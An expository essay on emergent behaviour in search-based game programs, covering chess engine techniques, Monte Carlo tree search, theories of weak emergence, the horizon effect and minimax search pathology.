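# Emergent behaviour in large search-based systems, and why it is hard to anticipate from the design

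## How a search program chooses, and what "emergent" means here

A search-based program makes decisions by generating many possibilities, scoring each one, and acting on the best it finds. Chess engines and Go programs work this way. So do constraint solvers, which look for values that satisfy a list of conditions, and systems that write other programs by trying out candidates. The builder sets all of the program's design parameters, including how deep the search goes, how much each feature of a position counts, which possibilities to leave out, and how much memory and how many processors to use. Even so, these programs regularly do things that their builders neither intended nor predicted from the design. Some of these things are failures, and others are better than anything the builder would have chosen.

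Chess is the easiest place to learn the machinery, and most of the other cases reuse its parts.

### The tree and the score

Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described the basic scheme years before anyone had run a full chess program. The positions reachable from the current one form a search tree, with a branch for each legal move. A ply is one move by one side. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, according to Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search* (Shannon used 30), so the tree has roughly 35^d positions at a depth of d plies. That is 1,225 positions at two plies, about 1.5 million at four and about 1.8 billion at six. Shannon estimated that a whole game of 40 moves a side has 10^120 variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

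So the search has to stop early, before it establishes who wins. The program then scores the position with an evaluation function, a formula that doesn't look any further ahead. Shannon's version counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. The king counts for 200 points, to represent checkmate. Suppose White is a knight ahead but has two more isolated pawns than Black and ten fewer legal moves. The score is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1, the same as for being one sound pawn ahead, so the program treats the two situations as equal.

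Shannon said that the smaller weights were his own rough estimates and that such chess principles hold only statistically. He also noted that changing the weights would change the machine's style of play. For example, high penalties for weak pawns would make it a positional player.

### Minimax, and a branch cut short

Scores at the bottom of the tree have to become a choice at the top. Minimax does this by passing scores upward on the assumption that each side picks its own best move: White takes the highest score on offer, Black the lowest. Shannon's illustration has three possible moves for White and three replies to each, and the three moves come out at +1, −7 and −6. Any nine scores with those minima would serve. Take these:

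| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +9, +10 | −7 |
| C | +5, −6, +2 | −6 |

Move B contains the two best outcomes on the board, but Black will not allow either of them. White plays A and expects +1.

The program can reach that answer without scoring all nine positions. Suppose it works through the table from left to right. Move A guarantees White +1. The first reply to move B scores −7, so Black can hold B to −7 or lower, whatever the other two replies score. B is therefore worse than A, and the program skips the +9 and the +10. The first reply to move C scores +5, which doesn't rule C out, but the second scores −6, which does, so the program skips the last reply. It has scored six positions instead of nine. This shortcut is called alpha-beta, after the two bounds the program carries through the tree, which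 are the best results guaranteed to each side so far.

If the −6 had come first in its row, five positions would have been enough. Knuth and Moore proved in 1975 that five is the minimum for a tree of this shape. With W moves at each position and a depth of D plies, the minimum is W to the power D/2 (rounded up), plus W to the power D/2 (rounded down), minus 1. For chess at six plies, that comes to 85,749 positions, compared with 1.8 billion for full minimax. The saving depends heavily on trying good moves first, so programmers put much work into move ordering. With the depth and the scores fixed, alpha-beta gives the same value as full minimax in whatever order it tries the moves.

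### What engines add to the basic search

A position's score makes sense only when no major change, such as a capture, is imminent. In Shannon's example of a queen exchange, White takes Black's queen and is nine points ahead for one ply, until Black takes back. A program that scored the position at that point would count the game as won. The usual remedy is quiescence search, a short extra search that starts where the normal one ends, follows mainly captures, and applies the evaluation function only once the position is quiet. Designers have to judge which moves to include. Some versions that Marsland describes follow a single sequence of exchanges, while others include every capture and every reply to a check. In 1991 he still thought such searches handled forks (one piece attacking two) and threats of mate poorly.

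Extensions deal with a similar problem higher up in the tree. When a line looks forcing, the program searches it deeper than the normal limit, for instance by allowing one more ply for each check along the way. Shannon had already pointed out that a check leaves the opponent so few replies that following it up takes little computation. A later refinement, the singular extension, searches deeper wherever one move seems much better than all its alternatives. A search described as "eight plies" may therefore run far past eight in one line and stop at exactly eight in the line next to it.

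Pruning means leaving out branches. Alpha-beta prunes safely because it drops only branches that cannot affect the result. Forward pruning is riskier because it drops moves that merely look unlikely to matter. One early method kept only the N most promising moves at each position, with N shrinking further down the tree. The danger, which Marsland quotes from the chess programmers Slate and Atkin, is that the search discards the key move near the top of the tree. Other methods assume that the side to move can always improve its position. A popular example is the null move, in which the program lets one side pass and, if that side is still doing well, does not search the branch in full. The assumption is nearly always true in chess, but it fails in zugzwang, where every available move makes the player's position worse. Marsland advised avoiding most forward pruning, though he made an exception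 for the null move and hoped for sounder methods. Engine builders have continued to prune heavily, since a program that prunes nothing searches less deeply in the same time.

The transposition table, or hash table, stores positions the program has already searched. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4, for example), and the table helps the program avoid analysing it twice. Most programs look positions up quickly using a scheme that Zobrist published in 1970. The programmer assigns a random number to each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The program combines the numbers for the pieces on the board into a key using exclusive-or, an operation on binary digits that cancels itself when repeated. When a piece moves to an empty square, the program can update the key with only two of these quick operations. Each entry holds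 the best move found, the score, whether that score is exact or only a bound, the depth of the search behind it, and data for checking that the entry belongs to this position. If the stored search was at least as deep as the one now needed, the program can reuse the score. If not, it tries the stored move first.

These parts affect one another, sometimes in ways that make the whole program faster. In the early 1970s programmers began to search one ply deep, then start again and search two, then three, mainly to control the time spent on a move. According to Marsland, the early experimenters were surprised to find that the repeated searches often took less time in total than searching straight to the full depth. This happens because the table stores the best moves from each round and the program tries them first in the next, which lets alpha-beta cut off more branches. Without the table, the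 advantage disappears. The speed-up came from the parts working together, and people discovered it by running the programs.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax did much worse at Go. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, attribute this to the far larger number of moves at each turn and the lack of any reliable evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) changed the situation from 2006 on. It grows the tree unevenly, a little at a time, and gives more effort to moves that have scored well so far, instead of searching all moves to a fixed depth.

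Each pass through the tree, or visit, has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the present position, the program moves down the tree it has built so far, choosing a branch at each point by a fixed rule.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position with untried moves, it adds one of the resulting positions to the tree.
3. Simulation: from there it plays the game out to the end, in the simplest version by random moves.
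4. Backpropagation: it carries the result back up the path, adds one to the visit count of every position on the way, and updates each average.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, which nearly always also has the highest average. The builders of a Go program named Erica made it keep searching whenever the two moves differed. Browne and colleagues report that this seemingly minor change raised its winning rate against another program, GNU Go, from 47% to 55%.

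The heart of the method is the selection rule. The best-known version, UCT, comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, who borrowed it from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best and the machines he has hardly tried. The program picks the move with the highest value of

average value + 2C × √(2 ln n ÷ m)

where n is the number of visits to the present position, m is the number of those visits that went to the move in question, and C is a constant the builder sets, often 1/√2 when results lie between 0 and 1. Say a position has had 100 visits. One move has taken 80 of them with an average of 0.60, and another has taken 20 with an average of 0.50. The first scores 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 and the second 0.50 + 0.96 = 1.46, so the weaker-looking move gets the next visit. As its visits mount up, its bonus shrinks. A move with no visits counts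 as infinitely attractive, which guarantees that every move gets at least one try.

*Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) points out that this method differs from minimax because it values a position as the mean of the results below it. In the table of nine scores, if each reply gets the same number of visits, move B averages +4 and move A only about +3.7, so B looks better even though it loses by force. The selection rule corrects this in time, because at Black's turn it favours replies that are good for Black. The −7 reply therefore gets more and more visits, which lowers B's average. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with enough time and memory the chance of choosing a wrong move goes to zero. A real program has limited time and memory, and until it has visited a refutation often enough, the average can hide it. Browne and colleagues cite work arguing that UCT does badly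 in games with many "trap states", positions from which a loss is only a few moves away, and that chess has many of these and Go relatively few.

Current programs put a neural network inside the loop. *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) describes the resulting method, PUCT, as the standard one and lists AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, all from the company DeepMind, among its users. The four steps survive with one replacement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for MuZero: the network's estimate of the new position takes the place of the played-out game. The network also supplies a prior for every move, its estimate before any search of how likely that move is to be the right one. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on the Go program KataGo, the rule is

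average value + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + m)

with P for the prior, N for the visits to all the moves in the position together, m for the visits to this one, and c set to 1.1.

The prior makes the search much more efficient, but it also means that some moves may not be tried early. After 400 visits, an untried move has a bonus of 8.8 if its prior is 0.4, but only 0.011 if its prior is 0.0005. When a low-prior move is first tried then depends heavily on the value the program assumes for untried moves. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), which traces the prior-weighted rule to work by Rosin in 2011 and Silver and colleagues in 2017, treats an untried move as a loss, with a value of −1. By the formula and constants given there, the search would make well over 100,000 visits in a level position before first trying a move with a prior of 0.0005. As a partial remedy, KataGo adds random noise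 to the priors at the top of the tree in its training games, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network would have passed over.

### Two readings of "emergent"

In programs like these, emergent behaviour is regular behaviour of the whole program that no single part was written to produce and that people usually discover by running it. The speed-up from repeated searches fits this definition. The word "emergent" has a long and rather unclear history in philosophy, so it matters which sense is meant.

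*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the most exact account of emergence. Bedau considers a system whose parts change from one step to the next according to a rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the external conditions "but only by simulation", meaning that the only way to derive it is to apply the rule over and over. For a closed system without randomness, the external conditions are just the starting state. Bedau wanted to avoid "strong" emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that its parts cannot account for, because he found it uncomfortably like magic.

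His main example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a living cell survives if two or three were. The glider, a pattern of five living cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal, so anyone can work out where it will be after a million steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in all directions. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Both patterns start with five living cells and follow the same rule, but only the glider has a known shortcut for predicting what it will do.

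A chess engine fits the scheme fairly well. The search procedure and the evaluation function are the rule, the position and the settings are the starting state, and the large-scale property might be a tendency to give up pawns in a certain kind of endgame. Shannon made nearly the same observation in 1950, when he wrote that the designer can in principle calculate the move the machine will choose in any position, but that in practice the calculation would take far too long.

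Bedau insisted that his definition was not about human ignorance. Even a supercalculator that knew the starting state perfectly would have to go through the steps, only faster. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that a definition based on what can be derived is still about knowledge, and Epstein's complaint that the idea tries to preserve a "mystery gap" between the parts and the whole. Others define emergence by surprise. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles at the lower level. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, applies the term to unexpected behaviour that is not easily predictable from the components. Rushby's slides, *Emergent Misbehavior*, cover failures that nobody predicted from a system's components or design. He asks whether these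 are emergent or just unexpected and answers "Probably the latter", though he thinks it may still be useful to treat them as a separate kind.

The sceptics are right about a good deal when it comes to search programs. Bedau concedes that he has no proof that there is no shortcut for predicting the R pentomino's behaviour, and he relies on the evidence that nobody has found one. Nobody has such a proof for a chess engine's habits either, so "only by simulation" tends to mean that nobody has managed it another way. How far people can forecast an engine's behaviour without running it has to be settled by evidence in each case. Bedau also admits that his definition is very broad, and that even a knife's capacity to slice bread might qualify. Almost any move from a deep search would qualify too, so the definition is a poor way to pick out the interesting cases.

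Surprise is a worse criterion, though, because it fades. If "emergent" meant "surprising to us", the speed-up from repeated searches would have stopped being emergent once programmers understood it, although the programs still behaved the same way. The requirement that no single part was meant to produce the behaviour avoids this problem, and it also allows for prediction. Bedau notes that most random starting patterns in Life soon produce a glider, and that anyone can estimate the frequency by running a large sample, even though the fate of a particular pattern is usually unknown until someone runs it.

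### Bugs, bad combinations and correct surprises

Suppose an engine leaves its queen where the opponent can take it, for no reason that anyone watching can see. The cause may be a bug, a place where the code departs from its design. For example, the programmer may have forgotten to check the stored depth before reusing a score from the transposition table, so the engine uses a two-ply result in place of an eight-ply one. Adding the check restores the intended program. A program with bugs can still win games. Deep Thought won the 1989 world computer championship convincingly while exhibiting what Marsland calls "several programming errors".

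A bad combination is harder to fix because no single line of code is wrong. In a zugzwang position, the null-move rule can work exactly as its author intended and the evaluation function can add up its terms correctly, yet the program still skips the one branch that matters. The builder can switch the rule off where zugzwang is likely, but that changes the design and slows the search. Marsland describes the horizon effect, in which a program makes delaying moves that push a loss past its depth limit, as an unresolved defect in all chess programs of his day, whether or not their code had errors.

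The move may also be right. Shannon warned that a program should not screen out moves that put a piece where the opponent can capture it, since such moves are often very strong and the capture turns out to be impossible or fatal. He also foresaw that a machine of this type would readily sacrifice a queen if the gain came within its search limits. Ordinary minimax is enough to produce such sacrifices. Shannon could predict that they would occur, but he could not have said in which positions without doing the machine's calculation himself.

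The board alone does not show which explanation is true. Comparing the code with the design can reveal a bug. Whether the move was good is a separate question, and answering it takes a deeper search than the one that produced the move, or a proof, which nobody has for most chess positions.

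## The horizon effect: postponing a loss beyond the search depth

The best-studied bad combination in chess programs is between their two most basic parts, the depth limit and the evaluation function. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world correspondence chess champion, named it the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he wrote that it causes "unpredictable evaluation errors", which he traced to the way the evaluation function interacts with the rule for stopping the search. Programmers had noticed examples since the early 1950s, but according to his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), nobody had named the phenomenon or properly catalogued its causes.

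A program scores a line only at the point where the search stops. The score includes the loss of a bishop captured on the last ply, but may omit the loss if the capture comes a little later. Minimax picks the best score from many thousands of lines, so if one line delays the loss past the search limit and gives up little else, the program will play it. The search therefore systematically favours lines that postpone losses beyond its limit, which is why the chess programmer Robert Hyatt (2006), in *What is horizon effect?*, objected to describing the effect as a mere failure to look far enough.

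Berliner called the error "unpredictable", which is true of individual positions. Whether it occurs depends on whether a delaying move is available, what that move sacrifices and where exactly the search stops, so nobody can predict it from the settings. But once Berliner had described the general pattern, people could construct positions that would trigger it. The hidden event can also be a draw rather than a loss of material, as it was for the engine Rybka.

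### The trapped bishop

In the standard example from the thesis, a black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, another black pawn advances to c4 and traps it. Any club player would see that the bishop is lost. Berliner supposes that the program searches three plies and then runs a quiescence search of captures.

The program first tries 1. Bb3 c4 followed by any third move, and the quiescence search finds that White loses the bishop. The program then tries 1. e5, which attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight in an even trade, so Black does better to capture the pawn. White plays 2. Bb3, which uses up the three plies. Black has no capture that wins the bishop, and the quiescence search doesn't consider the advance to c4 because it is not a capture. The program therefore scores the line as the loss of one pawn, with the bishop safe, and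 plays 1. e5.

One move later the threat is still there. Berliner expected the program to continue by giving up a rook for a bishop, again to gain time for Bb3. He had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that White will lose a bishop worth 3 points whatever happens. White can postpone the loss by offering pawns, each with a threat that Black must answer by taking the pawn. Each offer loses White 1 point and takes two plies, one for the offer and one for the capture. The program searches four plies.

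| White's plan | Within four plies | Score at four plies | Score once the bishop has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the loss | Black takes the bishop | −3 | −3 |
| Offer one pawn | Black takes a pawn, then the bishop | −4 | −4 |
| Offer two pawns | Black takes two pawns | −2 | −5 |

The program picks the line it scores at −2, which actually leads to −5. It may end up even worse off, because it searches again after each move. Once one pawn is gone, accepting the loss of the piece scores −4, while offering two more pawns scores −3, so the program plans to give up a third pawn. Hyatt recalls a famous tournament game in which a program repeated the same calculation, 3 − 1 = 2, move after move until it ran out of pawns, and then lost the piece anyway.

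A deeper search must give up more pawns to push the loss beyond its horizon. Filling six plies takes three pawns, which equal the bishop in value, and filling eight takes four, so an eight-ply search no longer delays the loss. But if the threatened piece is a queen, worth 9, giving up four pawns still scores better than losing it. Marsland gives a position in which an eight-ply search finds that Black can "save" the queen by putting four pawns one after another in the path of a bishop.

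### Why quiescence search does not cure it

A quiescence search misses the hanging bishop in the four-ply example, though this looks like the kind of loss it should catch, because it is White's turn when the main search ends. The side to move in a quiescence search can keep the present score if no capture improves on it, since in a real game it would usually have some reasonable quiet move. White has no useful capture, so it keeps the −2, and the search ends before Black can take the bishop.

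Making White play a quiet move would expose the loss, but the program would then have to search all of White's quiet moves, which would turn the short search into another full ply. In Berliner's own position, the capture search fails for a different reason. It misses the win even though it is Black's turn at the end, because the winning move is a quiet pawn advance. Adding moves that attack trapped pieces would cover this case but not others.

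Berliner called errors like these the negative horizon effect, in which delaying an unavoidable loss makes it appear to go away. He also described a positive horizon effect, which other writers had largely overlooked. In the positive effect, the program takes something too early because the search doesn't count gains beyond its depth limit, or it arranges its moves so that a temporary gain is still on the board when the search stops.

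One of his positions has White with a pawn close to promotion. With a three-ply search, the program advances the pawn immediately, because Black must then give up a knight for it. White gains material but may have to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. Two preparatory bishop moves, which Black can't prevent, would have forced the pawn through without allowing the knight sacrifice. In another position, White wants a knight on a strong central square, where a pawn can drive it straight back. The program exchanges pawns and rooks first, so that the knight arrives on the fifth and last ply and the search ends before the pawn can move. Black can still drive the knight back on the next move, and the exchanges can't be undone.

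### Extensions and Friedel's test positions

Richard Greenblatt's program of 1967 already had a partial remedy. Whenever the search found a new best line, the program looked two plies further along it to see whether the advantage held. This extra search exposes a threat that needs one move to carry out, as in the trapped-bishop position. Berliner pointed out that it misses threats that need two moves, and concluded that shifting the horizon alone could not adequately deal with the effect.

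Later programs mostly shifted the horizon selectively. According to Hyatt, checks and captures are the most common delaying moves because the opponent has to respond to them. The check extension adds one ply for each check, but a check and its reply take two, so four checks and their replies still use up four plies of search depth. The recapture extension likewise adds a ply when pieces are exchanged. Marsland and Björnsson, in *Variable Depth Search*, describe a related rule that adds a ply when a player has only one legal move. They write that designers really wanted to extend whenever there was only one sensible move, which is much harder to recognise. Programs also have to limit extensions, or the search grows without end, a problem that comes up again with Deep Blue.

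Manufacturers of chess computers in the 1980s did not always say which remedies they used. The journalist Frederic Friedel devised positions to find out and published some of them in a 1983 article. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) reprints the article with comments. In one position, Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs instead put four pawns, one after another, in the path of the attacking bishop, lost all four, and were left with a draw.

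Friedel used another position to trick a popular machine, the CC Sensory 9, on level 3. White is losing and can capture a knight in the corner, but the capture gives Black time to win. Friedel, playing White, moved his king away instead. The machine's search then found that the king could return and take the knight, so it gave up two pawns to push that capture beyond its search depth, which was enough for White to draw. If the king had stayed where it was, the search would have found the loss of the knight unavoidable, and the program would have ignored it and won. Friedel could plan this without seeing the code because he only needed to know the general mechanism and roughly how deep the machine searched.

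Sometimes the horizon effect produced the right move. In *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, Friedel (2020) describes giving one of the best table-top chess computers a composed problem by Leonid Kubbel. The solution begins with a knight sacrifice and ends in checkmate at the eleventh ply. After an hour and a half the machine chose the sacrifice, although it could not search eleven plies deep. A reader, Timm Deeg, moved the white king and knight and showed that the machine had not found the mate. It had chosen the sacrifice because this pushed Black's pawn promotion beyond its search depth. When Friedel let the machine run all night, it switched back to a losing move.

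Berliner was right about how the horizon effect works but too pessimistic about what it implied. In his 1973 paper, he argued that the programs of the day could not be extended to master level. He proposed replacing the fixed depth limit with a search that applies the same rules throughout and ends when the position is resolved, and he built a program, CAPS-II, to do this. It solved some deep tactical problems, but he admitted in his thesis that it did not play very good chess. Belle, a machine designed for fast, deep search, earned a United States master rating in 1983. Marsland records that its builders received a $5,000 prize for this from a fund Berliner administered.

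### Null moves and zugzwang

Deeper search depends on pruning, but null-move pruning, one of the most effective kinds, brings back the horizon effect. It relies on the fact that having the move is usually an advantage. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes a regular swing in scores between odd and even search depths to the same fact.

Suppose White is to move in some branch with ten plies left, and Black already has an alternative higher in the tree that holds White to +1. The program lets White pass and searches Black's replies six plies deep, instead of the nine it would search after a real move. If White still scores +1 or better after Black has had two moves in a row, White should do at least that well with a real move. Black will avoid the branch, so the program drops it.

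Null-move reasoning fails in zugzwang, where every move harms the player who makes it. For example, White might have a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the other. If it is White's turn, the white king has to leave its pawn unprotected, and White loses. If White could pass, the black king would have to leave its pawn instead, and White would win. The null-move search therefore scores this lost position as a win for White. Such positions are rare in the middle game but fairly common when only kings and pawns are left, so programs have generally switched the null move off in those endings.

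The shortened search is a separate source of error, which *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) measured with the engine Genesis. R is the number of extra plies the program cuts from the search after a pass, so R = 3 gives the six plies in the example above. The figures for positions searched and problems solved come from 138 tactical tests at ten plies, and the figures for mates come from 434 positions searched to eight plies.

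| Version | Positions searched | Problems solved | Mates in four found |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 11.0 billion | 71 | 433 |
| R = 2 | 1.9 billion | 66 | 385 |
| R = 3 | 0.9 billion | 65 | 379 |
| R = 3, verified | 1.4 billion | 71 | 431 |

A mate in four takes seven plies, so an eight-ply search should find it. With null-move pruning at R = 2, then the usual setting, Genesis missed 49 of the 434 mates. Zugzwang explains few if any of these misses, because the experiment excluded positions in which either side had only a king and pawns. The search after the null move, or pass, stopped too early to reach the threat, so the program discarded the branch.

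When the null-move search indicates that a branch can be cut, the verified version first reduces the depth by one ply and searches the real moves. It allows immediate cuts only further down that branch. If no real move reaches the score that passing did, the position is a zugzwang and the program searches it again at the original depth. This version scored 68.5 out of 100 against the ordinary one with R = 2.

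Engine programmers have not always found that verification helps. lucasart, in *Verification search*, tried a form of it in the engine DiscoCheck and got 152 wins, 149 losses and 199 draws. Five hundred games are too few to rule out a gain of 20 Elo points (the Elo gap between two players gives the expected score), but the result doesn't suggest a large gain. kbhearn's explanation, in *What is verification search & what is it for ?*, is that zugzwang is too rare to affect playing strength much. The Chessprogramming Wiki reports that Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's early developers, thought verification had almost nothing to do with zugzwang. The Genesis figures fit his view quite well, since verification recovered nearly all the missed mates in tests that mostly excluded zugzwang.

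Present engines combine several safeguards. The engine Fruit uses null moves even in the endgame but adds a verification search there, according to GNU's *Null move*, a page of the GNU Chess manual. For Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, an anonymous and undated guide, *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, says that the program tries a null move only when the evaluation function already puts the position at or above the bound. The reduction it gives is then far larger than in Genesis:

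depth ÷ 3 + 4 + (up to 6 more, depending on how far the evaluation exceeds the bound)

At a depth of 18 plies, the reduction is between 10 and 16 plies, so the program can discard an 18-ply branch after searching only eight plies, or as few as two. According to the guide, null-move pruning is about 99.5% accurate, which would explain why it is worth using, but a program that makes millions of these decisions will still get many wrong.

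Verification has limits here too, because the verifying search is itself shortened. A contributor to the forum thread *fixing the null move search "bug"* complained that an earlier Stockfish, with a similar formula, would practically never solve some positions containing several zugzwangs. He also objected to null-move pruning on principle, because without a safeguard the program may miss the best move "even at infinite depth". Searching deeper helps against an ordinary horizon error, but in a true zugzwang a deeper null-move search can confirm the wrong answer.

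### What remains in current engines

Modern chess engines no longer show the crude examples of the horizon effect. Friedel reports that even a small engine running in a web browser, with a thousandth of a second per move, wins the rook position that defeated the machines of 1983. Stockfish has also dropped the check extension, one of the classic remedies. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240209-1806* (2024) records its removal after some 97,000 test games, in which the version without it won slightly more often than it lost.

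The programmer Martin Sedlak (2024), in *Why is Stockfish removing killer moves in move ordering ?*, objected that removing check extensions would cripple an engine tactically. He argued that the change should be judged on a set of hard tactical positions, not by Elo. Both sides may be right, since an engine can lose the ability to solve some rare positions without losing more games. Stockfish still extends its search in other ways, though in February 2025 its developers also removed extensions of four plies at a time (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250202-1244*, 2025).

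Scores from shallow searches remain unreliable. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) used Stockfish 17.1 to score the starting positions of a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. None of the three positions that looked best for White at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20. By depth 40 the leading positions all scored close to +0.79 pawns, and the study concludes that the large early advantages were mostly artifacts of shallow search. This is evidence that scores depend on search depth, but not specifically of the horizon effect, since a score can change without any move that delays a loss. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) presents machine-made puzzles on which Stockfish often needs a long search, but attributes the difficulty to the number of pieces and lines.

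A position in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) looks much more like Berliner's effect. Black is in check and has one legal reply, after which Black threatens checkmate on two squares. White can still give five different checks, but each loses the queen or rook that gives it. At depth 12, Stockfish scored the position at −637 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), a heavy disadvantage for White. At depth 18, it found a forced mate for Black in eight moves. The most likely explanation is that White's sacrifices delay the mate past the shallower limit, as the pawns do in the four-ply example. Here, though, White is lost whichever move the engine chooses.

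## Games in which searching deeper gives worse decisions

Most remedies for the horizon effect consist of searching deeper where it matters, and they work because chess programs nearly always play better with more depth. Around 1980 two computer scientists, Donald Beal at the University of London and Dana Nau, later at the University of Maryland, independently found that in some games a program that applies minimax correctly makes worse decisions the deeper it searches, unless it reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this search pathology, or sometimes game-tree or lookahead pathology. Programmers had long assumed that deeper search improved play in any game.

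Beal set out to calculate how much a program gains from searching, and found that searching made its decisions worse. In his calculation, the harm comes from ordinary errors in the evaluation function, which minimax can amplify as it passes scores up the tree. It does not depend on an event lying just past the search limit.

### How errors grow on the way up

Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, explain the mechanism with a small example. Each position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The evaluation function misjudges each position 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. If both moves win, a program that looks one ply ahead misjudges the position only if it misjudges both moves, a 1% chance. If only one move wins, it misjudges the position only if it misses the winning move and judges the losing one correctly, a 9% chance. If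 both moves lose, a single mistake makes the position look won, and the chance of at least one mistake is 19%. Searching one ply therefore reduces the errors about won positions but nearly doubles the errors about lost ones.

The overall effect depends on the proportion of lost positions. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, a thesis that includes his 1980 analysis, assumed that this proportion is the same at every level of the tree, which fixes its value when each position has two moves. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent, so if w is the share of won positions, then 1 − w = w². This gives w ≈ 0.618, so about 0.382 of positions are lost.

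Let a be the chance of misjudging a won position and b the chance of misjudging a lost one. One ply further up, they become

new b = 1 − (1 − a)²

new a = [0.146 b² + 0.472 b(1 − a)] ÷ 0.618

The formula for b is the case in which both moves lose. In the formula for a, 0.146 is the share of positions with two winning moves (0.382²) and 0.472 is the share with exactly one (2 × 0.382 × 0.618). Dividing by 0.618 gives the chance of error among won positions only. These are special cases of formulas that Mitja Luštrek sets out in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*. Starting from 10% for both kinds of error, they give:

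| Plies searched | Won positions misjudged | Lost positions misjudged | All positions misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 19.0% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 26.6% | 16.0% |

The last column only goes up, but the two middle columns rise and fall because a position that is won for one player is lost for the other.

In Beal's model, errors grow faster with search depth when each position has more moves. Each extra ply multiplies a small error rate by Bk ÷ (1 − k), where B is the number of moves per position and k is the share of positions that are lost. This factor is 1.24 for two moves, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty. Chess has close to forty moves per position.

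These figures are for judging a position, but a program has to choose a move. Suppose one of its two moves wins and the other loses. It picks the losing move if it misjudges both, and has to guess if it misjudges only one, so its chance of error is ½(a + b), the rule Luštrek gives. Here a and b are the values for the positions after the move, which are searched one ply less deeply. Searches of one, two, three and four plies therefore choose wrongly 10.0%, 13.1%, 14.0% and 18.0% of the time. As the depth increases further, the error rate approaches 50%, the same as choosing at random.

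### Nau's theorem

Nau proved that the same thing happens in an infinite family of games. His paper *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) considers trees without draws, in which every position is a forced win for one player or the other. He calls a position critical if the player to move has a forced win, because a wrong move there could throw it away. In the tree G(m, n), every position has m + n moves, and at each critical position exactly m of them are correct and n are wrong.

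The evaluation function gives whole-number scores from 0 to r. Its errors are independent from one position to the next, and it is as likely to underrate a won position by a given amount as to overrate a lost one by that amount. P is the list of probabilities with which it gives each score to a won position. Let D(m, n, P, d) be the probability that a minimax search d plies deep picks a correct move at a critical position. Then, for almost every P and for all but finitely many values of m and n,

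D(m, n, P, d) → m ÷ (m + n) as d → ∞

A player who chose moves at random would be right with probability m ÷ (m + n), so the theorem means that the search's choices become no better than random as it goes deeper. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a P picked at random has zero probability of being one. Nau illustrated the theorem on G(1, 1) with five evaluation functions, and the probability of a correct choice approached 0.5 with all of them.

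The trees are infinite, but cutting one off at any point gives a finite game with the same problem. Searching deeper still makes the program's decisions increasingly random until the search reaches the end of the game, where the program can use the actual results and play perfectly.

Nau traced the effect to ties. As the search gets deeper, all the moves at a critical position become more likely to receive the same score, which leaves the program with no basis for choosing among them. He wrote that the effect did not appear to occur in chess or checkers, though he believed that most games have an underlying tendency towards it that other factors usually override.

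### A board-splitting game

The trees G(m, n) are mathematical constructions, but a game with simple rules behaves the same way. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised it to study the efficiency of search procedures. It starts with a board on which each square is marked at random as a win or a loss. One player cuts the board vertically into equal parts and keeps one, then the other cuts that part horizontally and does the same. They alternate until a single square is left, which decides the game. A natural evaluation function counts the winning squares that remain.

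Hermann Kaindl (1988), in *Minimaxing Theory and Practice*, notes that Nau found no pathology in versions lasting seven moves or fewer. It appears in longer games. Wilson and colleagues generated 10,000 games of ten moves, with an evaluation function that was wrong 10% of the time, and minimax made fewer correct decisions as they increased the search depth.

Nau also tried a variant that differs only in its starting board. He assigned +1 or −1 to every possible cut and marked each square by adding up the numbers for the sequence of cuts that leads to it. Squares reached by mostly the same cuts then tend to have the same result, as do neighbouring positions in the tree, and Nau found that the pathology disappeared in this variant.

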